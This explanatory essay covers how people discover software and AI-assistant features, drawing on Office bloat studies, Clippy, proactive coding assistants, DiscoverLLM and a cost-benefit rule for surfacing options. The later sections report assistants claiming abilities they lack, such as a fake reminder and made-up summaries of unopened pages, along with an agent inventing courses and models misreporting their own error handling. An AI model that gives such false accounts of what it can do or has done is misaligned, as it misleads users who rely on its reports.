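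On average, people knew 51% of the functions and used 27%. Nobody used 42 of the functions, and only 57 were used by more than half of the participants. The other 166 were used by some people but not most. A designer who kept only what the majority used would have removed those 166, and nearly everyone would probably have lost a function they used.

People's opinions were just as divided:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
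|---|---|---|
| I want only the functions I use | 24.5% | 66.0% |
| I prefer to have unused functions tucked away | 45.3% | 39.6% |
| It is important to me that I continually discover new functions | 50.9% | 30.2% |
| I have a hard time finding functions unless I use them regularly | 58.5% | 35.8% |
| Wading through unfamiliar functions can be annoying or frustrating | 62.3% | 20.8% |

Most people found the clutter a nuisance, but few wanted the unused functions removed. Some explained why in interviews. A lawyer whose secretary did the formatting wanted page numbering within reach in case the secretary was away. A graduate student enjoyed coming across functions by accident, though the student's answers showed that this had not happened often. McGrenere and Moore concluded that bloat has an objective part, the functions that nobody uses or wants, and a subjective part, the functions that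 some users value and others consider clutter.

The sample was small and not random, and people may misremember what they use. But usage logs would not have shown which functions people knew about and didn't use. On average, people used only 57% of the functions they knew, so they had noticed many of the unused ones and passed them over.

Automatic features fared worst. People in every occupation disliked them, and a librarian objected to the machine "second guessing me". A few people found the features saved time, but some did not know how to turn them off.

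Microsoft then tried hiding functions automatically, with Office 2000 menus that promoted the items a person used and demoted the rest. In *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, Microsoft admits that the menus made people less efficient, because an item could be in one place one day and gone two days later. It concludes that automatic customisation, unless perfect, "is usually worse than no customization at all". Microsoft was explaining why its next design was better, but the complaint closely resembles the one about the GPT-5 router. In both cases people could not predict what the software would do, so they could not learn from it.

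Hiding functions also leads people to ask for things they already have. Microsoft found that about half of the ten features people most often requested for Word were already in the program. It therefore made helping people discover features one of the main goals of the Office 2007 redesign.

A layered interface is a compromise that starts with a few functions and gives access to the rest when the person wants them. In a 1984 experiment, Carroll and Carrithers blocked every function of a word processor that beginners did not need for simple tasks. McGrenere and Moore report that these beginners worked significantly faster and made significantly fewer errors than those with the full program. For Word, McGrenere and Moore proposed a less strict design that would let people switch between the full screen and a reduced one. The reduced screen would perhaps have the most used 10% of functions,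 and people could add others to it.

In Findlater and McGrenere's PowerPoint experiment, starting with such a layer of fewer commands left people less aware of the advanced ones. This suggests that an assistant's first screen should be short, with a visible control for seeing more that stays in one place. It also suggests that a simple version suits people who do the same few tasks better than people whose work is about to change.

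### A rule for ranking options

Four quantities matter when a designer compares options: how much a person gains, how many people lack the option, what a wrong suggestion costs, and whether people can reverse a mistake. The designer can combine them as follows:

1. Multiply the monthly gain per person by the number of people who lack the option and would use it successfully if they saw it.
2. Subtract the cost of showing it to everyone else who would see it.
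3. Work out a separate total for applying the option automatically, and subtract the cost of every time the assistant would apply it wrongly.
4. Rule out automatic use if a person could not notice and undo a mistake.
5. Choose whichever remaining method has the higher total. If neither total is above zero, keep the option out of view, but make sure that people who ask about it can find it.

The net benefit of showing an option is *Nsg* − (*V* − *Ns*)*c*, where *N* is the number of people who lack the option, *s* is the share of them who would use it successfully, *g* is the gain to each of those users, *V* is the number of people who see the suggestion, and *c* is the loss to each person who sees it without benefiting.

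In the invented company from the audit, 280 people would benefit from spreadsheet analysis but had never noticed it. Suppose the company shows a notice about it to all 2,000 employees. If a quarter of the 280 start using it and each saves an hour a month, they save 70 × 60 = 4,200 minutes a month. If reading the notice takes the other 1,930 people half a minute each, they lose 965 minutes in total, so the company saves a net 3,235 minutes in the first month.

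An option that isn't worth showing to everyone may still be worth showing to a few people. Finding duplicate invoices, for example, might save more time per person, say two hours a month, but only 20 people need it. If a quarter of them use it, they save 600 minutes in total, while showing the notice to everyone would take up almost 1,000 minutes of their time. The company should therefore show it only to the 40 people who handle invoices, which cuts the time lost to about 18 minutes and makes the notice well worth having.

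The same arithmetic can help in deciding whether to use an option automatically. Suppose employees ask the assistant 10,000 questions a month, and reasoning would improve the answers to 1,000 of them, saving five minutes each after subtracting the wait. If people select reasoning by hand for 50 of these, they save 250 minutes. A router that sends 700 of them to the reasoning model saves 3,500 minutes. But if it also sends 900 easy questions there, and each wastes a minute, the total drops to 2,600. If each wastes four minutes, the router loses a net 100 minutes, even though it reaches 14 times as many hard questions as manual selection. Whether ChatGPT's router was worth having depended on numbers like these, but the published usage figures cover only how many people it reached.

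Most of these inputs will be ranges, as in the audit. If the two ends of a range lead to different decisions, the designer should run a small trial. The rule treats each option separately, although every new menu entry makes the others a little harder to find. It also counts a month's savings but not what a person learns from using an option. Someone who has used a visible button can ask for the same thing in another program, which is a reason to prefer showing an option when the totals are close. An assistant that applies an option automatically can keep some of this benefit by telling the user what it did and how to ask for it again.

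Usage data can be a poor substitute for the whole calculation. In August 2026, OpenAI began ranking ChatGPT's plugins by how many people keep using them after installation. This is better than counting installations because it gives less weight to plugins that people try once and abandon. But it tends to favour plugins that already have many users and, like message counts, undervalues help that people need only once a year.

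Reversibility works better as a limit on what an assistant does automatically than as one more factor to weigh against the time saved. A bookkeeper can delete an unwanted chart, but she can't unsend emails that gave 300 customers the wrong balance. The designer can still show her the option to email customers, as long as the assistant waits for her approval before sending anything.

### Options that could do harm

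The designer should set limits on options that could do serious harm before ranking them, because average minutes saved is the wrong measure for such options. Saving a thousand people half an hour each does not make up for one person losing their savings, and an average across users leaves out harm to anyone else.

Hiding a dangerous option offers little protection, because the option still works for anyone who asks, and people who intend harm will probably look harder for it than the bookkeeper does. If an option is too dangerous for general use, the assistant has to refuse it or restrict who can use it.

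When the main risk is to the user, a confirmation step is often enough. ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks requires confirmation before consequential actions on websites, such as payments. Since June 2026, users have also been able to choose whether ChatGPT requires confirmation before every use of a connected app, before any change, or only before important changes.

The default setting matters because many people never change it. In September 2026, OpenAI made "Allow low-risk actions" the default for new connections to health data, for anyone who had not chosen another setting. This lets ChatGPT use the data when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before, for example, emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's justification was that more than 70% of Health users already allowed such use. The rest did not, and new users who share their caution can change the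 setting only if they discover it. Someone who doesn't know the setting exists can't be said to have agreed to it. Asking everyone to choose when they connect their data would delay the majority by a few seconds.

If a capability could harm other people, the user's approval doesn't protect them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers to some requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, such as questions about virology. When the model has to refuse, it is trained to explain why and suggest safe alternatives. This also helps users discover what it can do, because a researcher who gets only a refusal may wrongly conclude that the assistant can't help with the subject at all. OpenAI restricts access to some specialist abilities instead. For example, laboratories need approval before they can use GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. OpenAI acknowledges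 that its safeguards on biology and cybersecurity sometimes affect legitimate requests too.

Options that protect users are the strongest candidates for automatic use. A person in acute distress is unlikely to open a menu and compare models. In 2025, OpenAI used its router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October, it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, which it said handled them equally well. When OpenAI ended routing for free users that December, it defended losing this safeguard by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests, The Decoder reported. Before removing an automatic feature, a designer should check whether it also protects people who would not think to ask for it.

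## Choosing when and how to suggest an option

Once a designer has decided to show an option, the bookkeeper still has to come across it when she can use it. A hint can stay on the screen all day, wait until she asks for help, or interrupt her. Each form takes a different amount of her attention and fails in a different way:

| Form | Example for the bookkeeper | Cost in attention | How failure shows |
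|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cue | A button labelled "Attach a spreadsheet" | A little screen space and an occasional glance | Nobody clicks, and the logs don't show why |
| Example requests | "Total my sales by region" under the text box | A few seconds of reading | People copy the examples word for word or assume they are the only requests that work |
| Help on demand | A reply to "What can I do here?" | None until she asks | People who don't know what they are missing never ask |
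| Suggestion tied to the task | "I can read the whole file" beside the figures she has just typed | A glance away from her work | People ignore it, or follow it when it doesn't fit |
| Question about what she wants | "Do you need totals, or customers whose orders have dropped?" | Time to think and reply | Vague answers, such as "not sure" |
| Unprompted offer | A pop-up offering to take over the adding | An interruption, plus the time to get back to work | People dismiss it, switch it off or complain |

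People complain about pop-ups but not about buttons they have never noticed, so a designer who relies on complaints will tend to make hints too weak.

Designers can try to strengthen a permanent cue by making it move. Eva Mackamul, a researcher in human–computer interaction, tested brief animations that hinted at hidden controls and found that they did not significantly change how much people used those controls. This doesn't prove that the animations had no effect. One possible explanation for the result is that movement draws attention to a control without explaining what it does. If the paper-clip icon wobbled, the bookkeeper might look at it and go back to typing, because she still wouldn't know that attaching the file would give her the totals.

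### Telling people their options or letting them ask

A voice assistant without a screen can't display a button, so its designers have to choose whether it reads out the options or waits for people to ask. Kirschthaler, Porcheron and Fischer compared the two in *What Can I Say?* (2020), using a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software.

Each participant ordered a takeaway by voice three times, choosing a cuisine, a restaurant, a dish and so on. For one order, the system listed the options at every stage. For another, it listed them only if the participant asked, and for the remaining order it gave no help. The researchers varied the sequence of the three conditions. They moved participants on to the next stage after two errors in a row.

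Horizon CDT's *Supporting discoverability in voice interfaces*, the researchers' own summary on the site of a doctoral training centre, compares both kinds of help with having none:

| Measure | Automatic hints | Help on request |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the order | Significantly shorter | Shorter, but not significantly |
| Errors | Significantly fewer | Significantly fewer |
| Turns in the conversation | Significantly fewer | Fewer, but not significantly |
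| Stages completed | Significantly more | Significantly more |
| Usability rating | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

People ordered faster with automatic hints, even though the prompts were longer, presumably because they made fewer wrong guesses. Automatic hints and help on request differed significantly only in the number of turns, and asking for help itself takes a turn. Most participants said they would rather ask for help if they used the system often. They also seemed to improve from one order to the next, which is a reason to give fewer hints as people gain practice.

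These results apply best to tasks with a few clear choices at each step. A speaker can read out five cuisines, but not everything that a general assistant can do. Help on request also suited the participants better than it would suit the bookkeeper. The participants knew they were ordering food and only had to find the right words, while the bookkeeper has no reason to ask for help.

### Suggestions tied to the task

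When the full list is too long to read out, the assistant has to choose what to mention. Amazon's Alexa had more than 26,000 "skills", or add-on abilities, by December 2017. *Skill Discovery in Virtual Assistants* (White, 2018) used Bing searches because White had no access to Alexa's usage records. Over 18 months, the 100 most popular skills (0.4% of the total) attracted two-thirds of the clicks on skill-related results. A skill's rating in Amazon's store had almost no correlation with its popularity (−0.05).

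White thinks it unlikely that the other 99.6% of skills were useless or met only very specific needs, and concludes that people need help finding out what their assistants can do. He may be right, but the clicks, like OpenAI's usage figures, can't show whether people were unaware of the other skills or didn't want them. His other reasons are more persuasive. A speaker gives few clues to its abilities, the list of skills keeps growing, and a message such as "Sorry, I cannot do this for you right now" doesn't help anyone ask a better question. Companies also announced new skills in weekly emails, which people read on another device when they didn't need the skills.

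White proposes recommending skills that suit the moment. He trained a model on 16 weeks of records from Microsoft employees who had volunteered to use a smart speaker with Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, and tested it on the last two weeks of the five-month dataset. Its score is roughly the chance that it ranks a skill someone used above one they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. With only the popularity of each skill as input, the model scored 0.651. Adding the person's context, such as their calendar and recent searches, raised this to 0.786, and adding their own habits raised it to 0.918. The full model still scored 0.894 when tested only on skills that a person was using for the first time.

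This shows that the model could predict what people would do, but not that its recommendations would have helped them. Even the first-time cases involved only skills that people had found. Someone who never discovers a skill leaves no record of using it, so a model trained on usage records could learn to recommend mainly what people would have found anyway.

White also warns that a good recommendation can come at a bad time. A smart speaker that talks unprompted may annoy people, or announce a private appointment to a whole meeting. An indicator light is less intrusive, but the suggestion may be much less useful by the time somebody notices the light.

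*Discovering Natural Language Commands in Multimodal Interfaces* (Srinivasan, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a tablet image editor that accepted both touch and speech, and suggested spoken commands when people touched something. The researchers designed three ways to show these suggestions. One opened a full list in the middle of the screen. Another showed a few commands next to the user's finger, chosen to suit the object under it. The third showed the commands beside the editor's existing controls.

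The software chose suggestions by first ruling out commands that didn't apply to the object, then favouring those that the person had rarely spoken and that it had rarely shown. It started with simple wording, such as "Apply a sepia filter", and added details like the filter's strength once the person had performed the operation twice.

The researchers tested the designs online, with each participant using one of them to make three photographs match a target. They discarded 7 of the 24 sessions because of faulty hardware or participants who had not followed the instructions. In the other 17, people spoke 834 commands:

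| Design | Participants | Mean commands per person | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 6 | 35 | 37 |
| Beside the finger | 5 | 52 | 64 |
| Beside the controls | 6 | 61 | 50 |

The researchers suggest that the two designs that put commands close to the work may have encouraged people to talk more. They had too little data for a significance test, and one woman accounts for much of the highest mean, which was for the third design. She read out every suggestion she saw and spoke 147 commands, explaining, "honestly I'm just doing whatever this directs me to do." Without her, the mean for that design drops to about 44, below the mean for suggestions beside the finger. Four of the five people who had suggestions beside the finger were novices at photo editing, compared with three of the other twelve, so experience may also have affected the results.

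Thirteen of the 17 participants said the suggestions helped them learn how to talk to the system. But nobody used the editor without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions helped. Of the 369 commands that failed, 39% were transcription errors and 35% came from not knowing what to say or how to say it. Some people also didn't know what the filters' names meant, so a suggestion to "add a morph filter" was little use to them. They went back to using touch and tried the filters one by one.

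Error messages were useful hints. When a command failed, the software tried to work out the cause and suggested a command that would work. Every participant used at least one of these suggestions. One started saying single words, such as "copy" and "border", to see which commands it would suggest. An assistant could likewise suggest something it can do when it can't fulfil a request, because the person has already shown what they want and stopped to read the reply.

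### Working out when to interrupt

Unprompted offers are the hardest to time, because the assistant has to guess both what a person needs and whether now is a good moment to mention it. Microsoft Research began working on this in 1993 with Lumière, a project to infer what users of Excel and other programs were trying to do. The researchers first tested whether people could infer users' goals, in another Wizard of Oz study described in *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998). Excel experts in a separate room watched users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system.

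The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and started experimenting with whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert would then take this as a sign of having guessed correctly and give more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began their advice with phrases like "if you are trying to do x". Designers who judge a hint by its clicks could repeat the experts' early mistake, because a click may only mean that the hint distracted someone.

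The prototype looked for clues like those the experts had used, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing an action or taking more steps than a task needed. A Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, estimated how likely the user was to need help with each of about 40 problems and how likely they were to want help at that moment. If the probability that they wanted help passed a threshold they had set, a small window appeared. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

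*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains how to calculate the probability threshold above which an assistant should act. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a person wants a particular kind of help. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *b* if they want it and loses *c* if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). The assistant can also ask first, which usually gains a little less than acting when the person wants help but loses much less when they don't.

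Suppose that the bookkeeper has given her assistant access to the sales file and is typing in her third dozen figures. The assistant could say nothing, ask whether she wants it to total the whole file, or open the file and total it straight away. The invented gains and losses, in minutes of her time, are:

| | She wants the totals | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +8 | −1 |
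| Total the file straight away | +10 | −6 |

Asking gains 8*p* − (1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is above zero when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Totalling the file without asking gains 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) minutes, which is more than asking gains when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The assistant should therefore say nothing below 11%, ask between 11% and 71%, and total the file without asking above 71%. If *p* is 40%, asking gains 2.6 minutes on average, while totalling the file without asking gains only 0.4.

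The answer changes if she is concentrating. Suppose she is halfway through tracing an error and would lose eight minutes to an unwanted interruption. If there is a 40% chance that the suggestion is useful, asking now loses her 1.6 minutes on average, and opening the file would distract her at least as much. If the assistant waits until she has finished, a useful suggestion might save her seven minutes instead of eight, because she will have typed more figures, but an unwanted question would again take only one minute of her time. Waiting to ask would then save her 2.2 minutes on average.

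Eight minutes may be too low for some work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work.

Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated from an email's wording whether the reader would want to open the calendar. It learned to do this from about 500 emails that called for scheduling and 500 that didn't. People wanted more time with longer emails before an offer of help, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted its delay to the email's length. When it couldn't identify a date and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an appointment. Users could set their own thresholds for when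 LookOut should ask and when it should act.

The calculation depends on its estimate of *p*, which is hardest to get for options people don't know about. LookOut kept learning by watching when people opened their calendars, which works because everyone knows calendars exist. An assistant that learned the same way from the bookkeeper would conclude that she never wants to attach a file. Lumière's clue about doing things the long way round suits her better, because it can reveal a need even if she has never used the option. The calculation also covers only one occasion. The first offer is worth more than the table shows, because it may teach her something she can use every month. A tenth offer after nine refusals is worth much less.

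### What went wrong with the Office assistant

In January 1997, Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, a set of animated characters that included Clippy the paperclip. The Assistant was based on the Lumière prototype but left out much of it. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but used only a few recent actions and kept no record of how skilled the user was. Its Bayesian part worked only when people asked for help, and the estimate of whether someone wanted help was not used to decide when the Assistant appeared.

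Instead, the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to make the character appear with tips. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls worrying that this would distract people. The prototype had shown its advice in a small window that people didn't have to close, with a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more".

Nobody released the original design to Office users, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded. Horvitz is also describing his own project, so his account is not independent. The experts in the Wizard of Oz study often struggled to guess what users wanted, so better timing would not have prevented every bad suggestion.

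Other researchers put more of the blame on the character itself. Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* found that people's reactions to such assistants depended on how the assistants were labelled, whether they appeared as characters and whether they behaved politely. The researcher Clifford Nass, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*, called Clippy's behaviour "abysmal" by the standards of a social relationship. People can ignore an irrelevant line of text more easily than a character that seems to expect an answer.

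### Proactive programming assistants

Language models can make much better guesses than the rules in Office 97, especially in programming, where the assistant can read the person's code. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat assistant that offered suggestions without waiting for a question. Each suggestion, such as a possible bug fix, appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could expand, preview in the code or dismiss. The timing depended on the programmer's recent activity.

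In a randomised experiment, programmers completed 12% to 18% more tasks with versions of this assistant than with an ordinary chat assistant. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* reports that, among 65 participants, the share who preferred the proactive assistant was 90% for the version that took account of what the programmer was doing, but 47% for a more persistent version that made suggestions more often, even though people still got more done with it. A company that measured only completed tasks could therefore end up with an assistant that many people would rather switch off.

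*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that people also need to see what an assistant is doing. Eighteen programmers each tried three versions of the same tool. The first responded only to requests. The second also stepped in at natural breaks in the work, sending messages and editing code directly. The third did this too, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and attached conversations to particular lines of code.

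The version that acted unprompted but had no cursor reduced the time people needed to understand its responses, compared with the version that waited for requests. But it disrupted their work, and they were less aware of what it was doing. The cursor and attached conversations significantly reduced the disruption and made people more aware of the assistant's actions. Even so, some participants felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it later.

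Waiting for a better moment seems to make suggestions more welcome. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites a two-month study in which delaying code suggestions based on feedback raised the share that programmers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%, though they still rejected most of them. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't always mean that programmers accept more suggestions. If an assistant cut its suggestions from 1,000 to 200 and the rate rose as it did in the study, programmers would accept about 37 instead of 49. The designer needs to know whether having 12 fewer accepted suggestions mattered.

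Researchers have also begun to test proactive assistants in ordinary work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. The assistant intervened 229 times, or about three times per developer per day. The study was too short to show whether people would start to ignore the suggestions after several months.

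Today's models should make better suggestions than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies, but people will still need time to return to their work after an interruption. It is less clear how well the results apply outside programming. If the bookkeeper's assistant can't see her spreadsheet, it has much less information to base suggestions on. People who completed more tasks also may not have learned what they could ask for. To measure that, researchers would have to turn the suggestions off after a few weeks and see whether people requested the same help themselves.

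### Helping people work out what they want

Sometimes an assistant can't suggest the right thing because the person hasn't decided what they want, and asking them may not help. Someone who requests an essay with "a unique tone" may not be able to say what kind, but may know as soon as they read a draft that it is too emotional.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, trained language models to help in such cases. They could not observe what real people had yet to realise they wanted, so they used a language model to simulate users whose wishes they knew in advance. The method works as follows:

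1. A language model takes a finished piece of work, such as a story, and lists its specific features.
2. It makes each feature more general in stages and arranges the results in a tree. "Includes a cat" might come under "includes a pet", which comes under "includes an animal".
3. The simulated user starts out aware of only the most general wishes and can't ask for anything more specific.
4. If the assistant asks directly about the next wish in the tree, or shows an example that satisfies it, the simulated user becomes aware of it and can now ask for it. Near misses, such as a dog instead of a cat, gradually have the same effect.
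5. The assistant earns one point for each wish that the user becomes aware of, and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

In the main training data, the penalty was 0.001 points for each token above 250. A 650-token reply that made the user aware of two wishes would score 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

The researchers used these scores to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models first learned to imitate high-scoring conversations and then to prefer the better of two replies. Qwen also had a third stage, in which it tried out several replies and learned from their scores. The table shows the share of wishes that simulated users became aware of within five turns, leaving out those that every model uncovered and those that none did:

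| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama, told to help users explore | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama, after two stages of training | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen, as released | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, told to help users explore | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, after three stages of training | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

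Training helped in five of the six cases, mostly by a few percentage points. Telling Llama to help users explore, without training it, made it worse because it mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Given the same instruction, Qwen offered concrete alternatives and improved in creative writing. When trained only to imitate good conversations, Qwen kept offering alternatives when it should have developed one. The models that did best switched between offering alternatives and developing one.

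Open questions did poorly in the test partly because the researchers programmed the simulated users to be unable to answer them. The team got similar gains with simulated users based on other language models, but these users followed the same basic rules. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real people, so results from simulated users need to be checked with real ones.

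Kim and colleagues did check theirs, with 75 people who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the model as released and 72% for the one told to help users explore. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used the trained model were also more satisfied with their writing and took less time. Some said the model had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

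When the bookkeeper attaches her file and types "analyse this", the assistant could show her a few rows each of sales by region, customers whose orders have dropped and invoices that look like duplicates, instead of asking what sort of analysis she wants. She might not have thought of the last two, but she could tell at a glance whether they were useful.

The assistant would also have some influence on what she decides she wants. DiscoverLLM's simulated users have fixed wishes, so a model can reveal them but can't persuade anyone to want something new. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence. If the bookkeeper picks the list of customers, it may be what she needed, or only the best of the three options on the screen. The assistant should therefore make it easy for her to reject all three. Her choice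 would be even harder to interpret if a company accepted payment to include one of the options.

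## Getting the assistant to describe itself correctly

People may ask an assistant what it can do, but its answer isn't always right. If the bookkeeper asks whether the assistant can read a whole sales file and it wrongly says no, she will go back to typing and probably never ask again. If it wrongly says that it can email her customers, it creates a false affordance, and she may think they have received statements that nobody sent.

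### Why the answer may be wrong

A language model learns from text that its developer collected before the product came out, so its training doesn't cover features the company adds later. Developers can list the current tools in the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, but those instructions may leave things out.

The right answer also varies between accounts. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, Plus subscribers at first had to switch it on, so the answer to "Can you run this code?" depended on whether the subscriber had done so.

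Models also tend to agree with the user. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien and colleagues describe an assistant that declined to decode a cipher. When the user insisted, it replied that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment", although it had no such environment.

Models also do not seem to describe their own behaviour especially accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their behaviour with their actual behaviour. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted it better. Larger models were no more accurate about themselves. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour.

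*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar mismatch in 14 models. When asked how they typically handle their own errors, the models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of their answers, but they explicitly admitted errors in only 22.9% of observed cases. Both papers are about habits rather than abilities, so they can't show how often a model is wrong about whether it can read spreadsheets. They suggest that a model may answer questions about itself from a general idea of what AI assistants are like.

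### Requests for abilities the assistant lacked

O'Brien and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a text-only website from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant could not open web pages, receive files, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a request for any of these suggested that the user had misjudged what it could do.

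Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. The researchers read the candidates and, after removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, had 754 left. Of these, 450 showed at least one of eight possible misconceptions:

| What the user seemed to assume | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | Learn a technique from a linked page | 221 |
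| It can calculate like a calculator | Work out an integral | 85 |
| It can run code | Run a program and test whether it works | 84 |
| It can produce pictures, sound or video | Draw a graph in the chat | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Repeat an instruction from last time | 8 |
| It can control the user's computer | Copy code to the clipboard | 7 |
| It knows about the latest software | Update code for the newest version | 6 |
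| It obeys a command to clear the chat | Type "clear" | 5 |

The assistant sometimes acted as if it could do things it couldn't. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, it said it had set one and added, "I will make sure to remind you at that time." Another user linked to a documentation page, and the assistant listed "key points" from the page even though it couldn't open it. The points described a different method from the one on the page.

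Explicit refusals, such as "I cannot", appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The rate was 62.9% when people wanted a picture or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they assumed the assistant could access the web. This may be because a text-only assistant can't easily fake a picture but can make up a summary of a web page.

The mistakes that were easier to hide also recurred more often. Users at 144 internet addresses assumed the assistant had web access, and at 26 of those addresses (18%) this happened in more than one conversation. There were no repeats at the 62 addresses where users requested non-text output. Those users may have learned from seeing the assistant fail, or they may have stopped using it and so disappeared from the records.

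The counts are minimums, and some users may have been testing the assistant rather than misunderstanding it. Many assistants can now browse the web and run code, so several of these requests would be reasonable today. The study covers only abilities the assistant lacked, so it can't show how often an assistant denies an ability it has, which is the mistake that would hurt the bookkeeper.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that companies should describe an assistant's abilities outside the chat, perhaps with icons or a standard specification sheet. Some users in the study asked the assistant directly and got a false "yes". Others got a correct "no" and kept insisting, which is understandable when they know the assistant makes things up. Even a true answer doesn't help users much if they can't tell it from a false one. The description also has to cover the particular product, because information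 about the underlying model doesn't show which tools are switched on.

The researchers suggest that marking missing features may matter more than marking present ones, because people tend to overestimate automated assistants. That makes sense for programmers who paste links into a text-only chat. But the bookkeeper underestimates her assistant, so she would gain more from an icon showing that it reads spreadsheets.

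### What first-time users expected of AI agents

Agents that can operate a computer raise the same problem, because their abilities are even less obvious. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people in the United States try two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None had used an AI agent before, though most used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development.

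Most people did reasonably well and were impressed, but the researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do. Some of the difficulties came from wrong beliefs about the agents. A few participants thought they had to give instructions one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others expected Operator to make slides itself, but it needed them to sign in to Google Slides. Its request to "Take Over" meant they should sign in and then hand back control, but some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

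People also underestimated the agents. One participant expected to have to supply material for the slides and was pleased to find that the agent did the research.

In other cases the agent failed to recognise its own limits. Operator could not control some slide-making websites, but it kept trying or froze without an error message. Participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and the interviewer had to step in. Manus made up courses for one participant's development budget, and the participant would have preferred it to say that it didn't know.

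Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, but Shome and colleagues did not count failures by cause, so we can't tell whether users' beliefs or the agents' ignorance caused more failures. They recommend that an agent and its user agree on a plan before work starts, listing the steps, the tools and what the user will have to do. This could help with both problems. Someone who reads "You will need to sign in to Google Slides" knows what to expect, and an agent that has to name a tool for each step might notice that it lacks one.

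### Looking up abilities in a register

An assistant can also check current documentation before it answers. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) tested this with 16 people who needed help with PowerPoint and Excel. One version of a GPT-4 assistant consulted the software's documentation and suggested better ways to word requests, while the other did neither. The researchers rated the first version's instructions 64.4% accurate for PowerPoint, compared with 37.5% for the second. For Excel, the figures were 65.7% and 45%.

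The documentation improved the assistant's answers but did not make people better at spotting the wrong ones. Participants' ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions with and without it, and nobody fully completed a task with either. The version without documentation told one participant to choose a "zigzag" animation that PowerPoint did not have, and the participant looked for it in vain. Khurana and colleagues found that many people blamed themselves when they couldn't follow the instructions.

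A capability register is a list of everything a system can currently do, which its developers update whenever a tool changes. If the list is short, the assistant can read all of it before answering. For longer lists, Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, describe a search method that Amazon uses on an internal platform:

1. When a developer adds a tool, a language model turns its entry into a fuller profile, with a summary, a description of what the tool does, keywords, and examples of when to use it and when not to.
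2. When a request arrives, a search engine picks out the 15 profiles that match it best.
3. A language model scores those 15 against the request. The system combines its scores with other signals, such as how closely the words match.
4. The system returns a ranked shortlist without running any of the tools.

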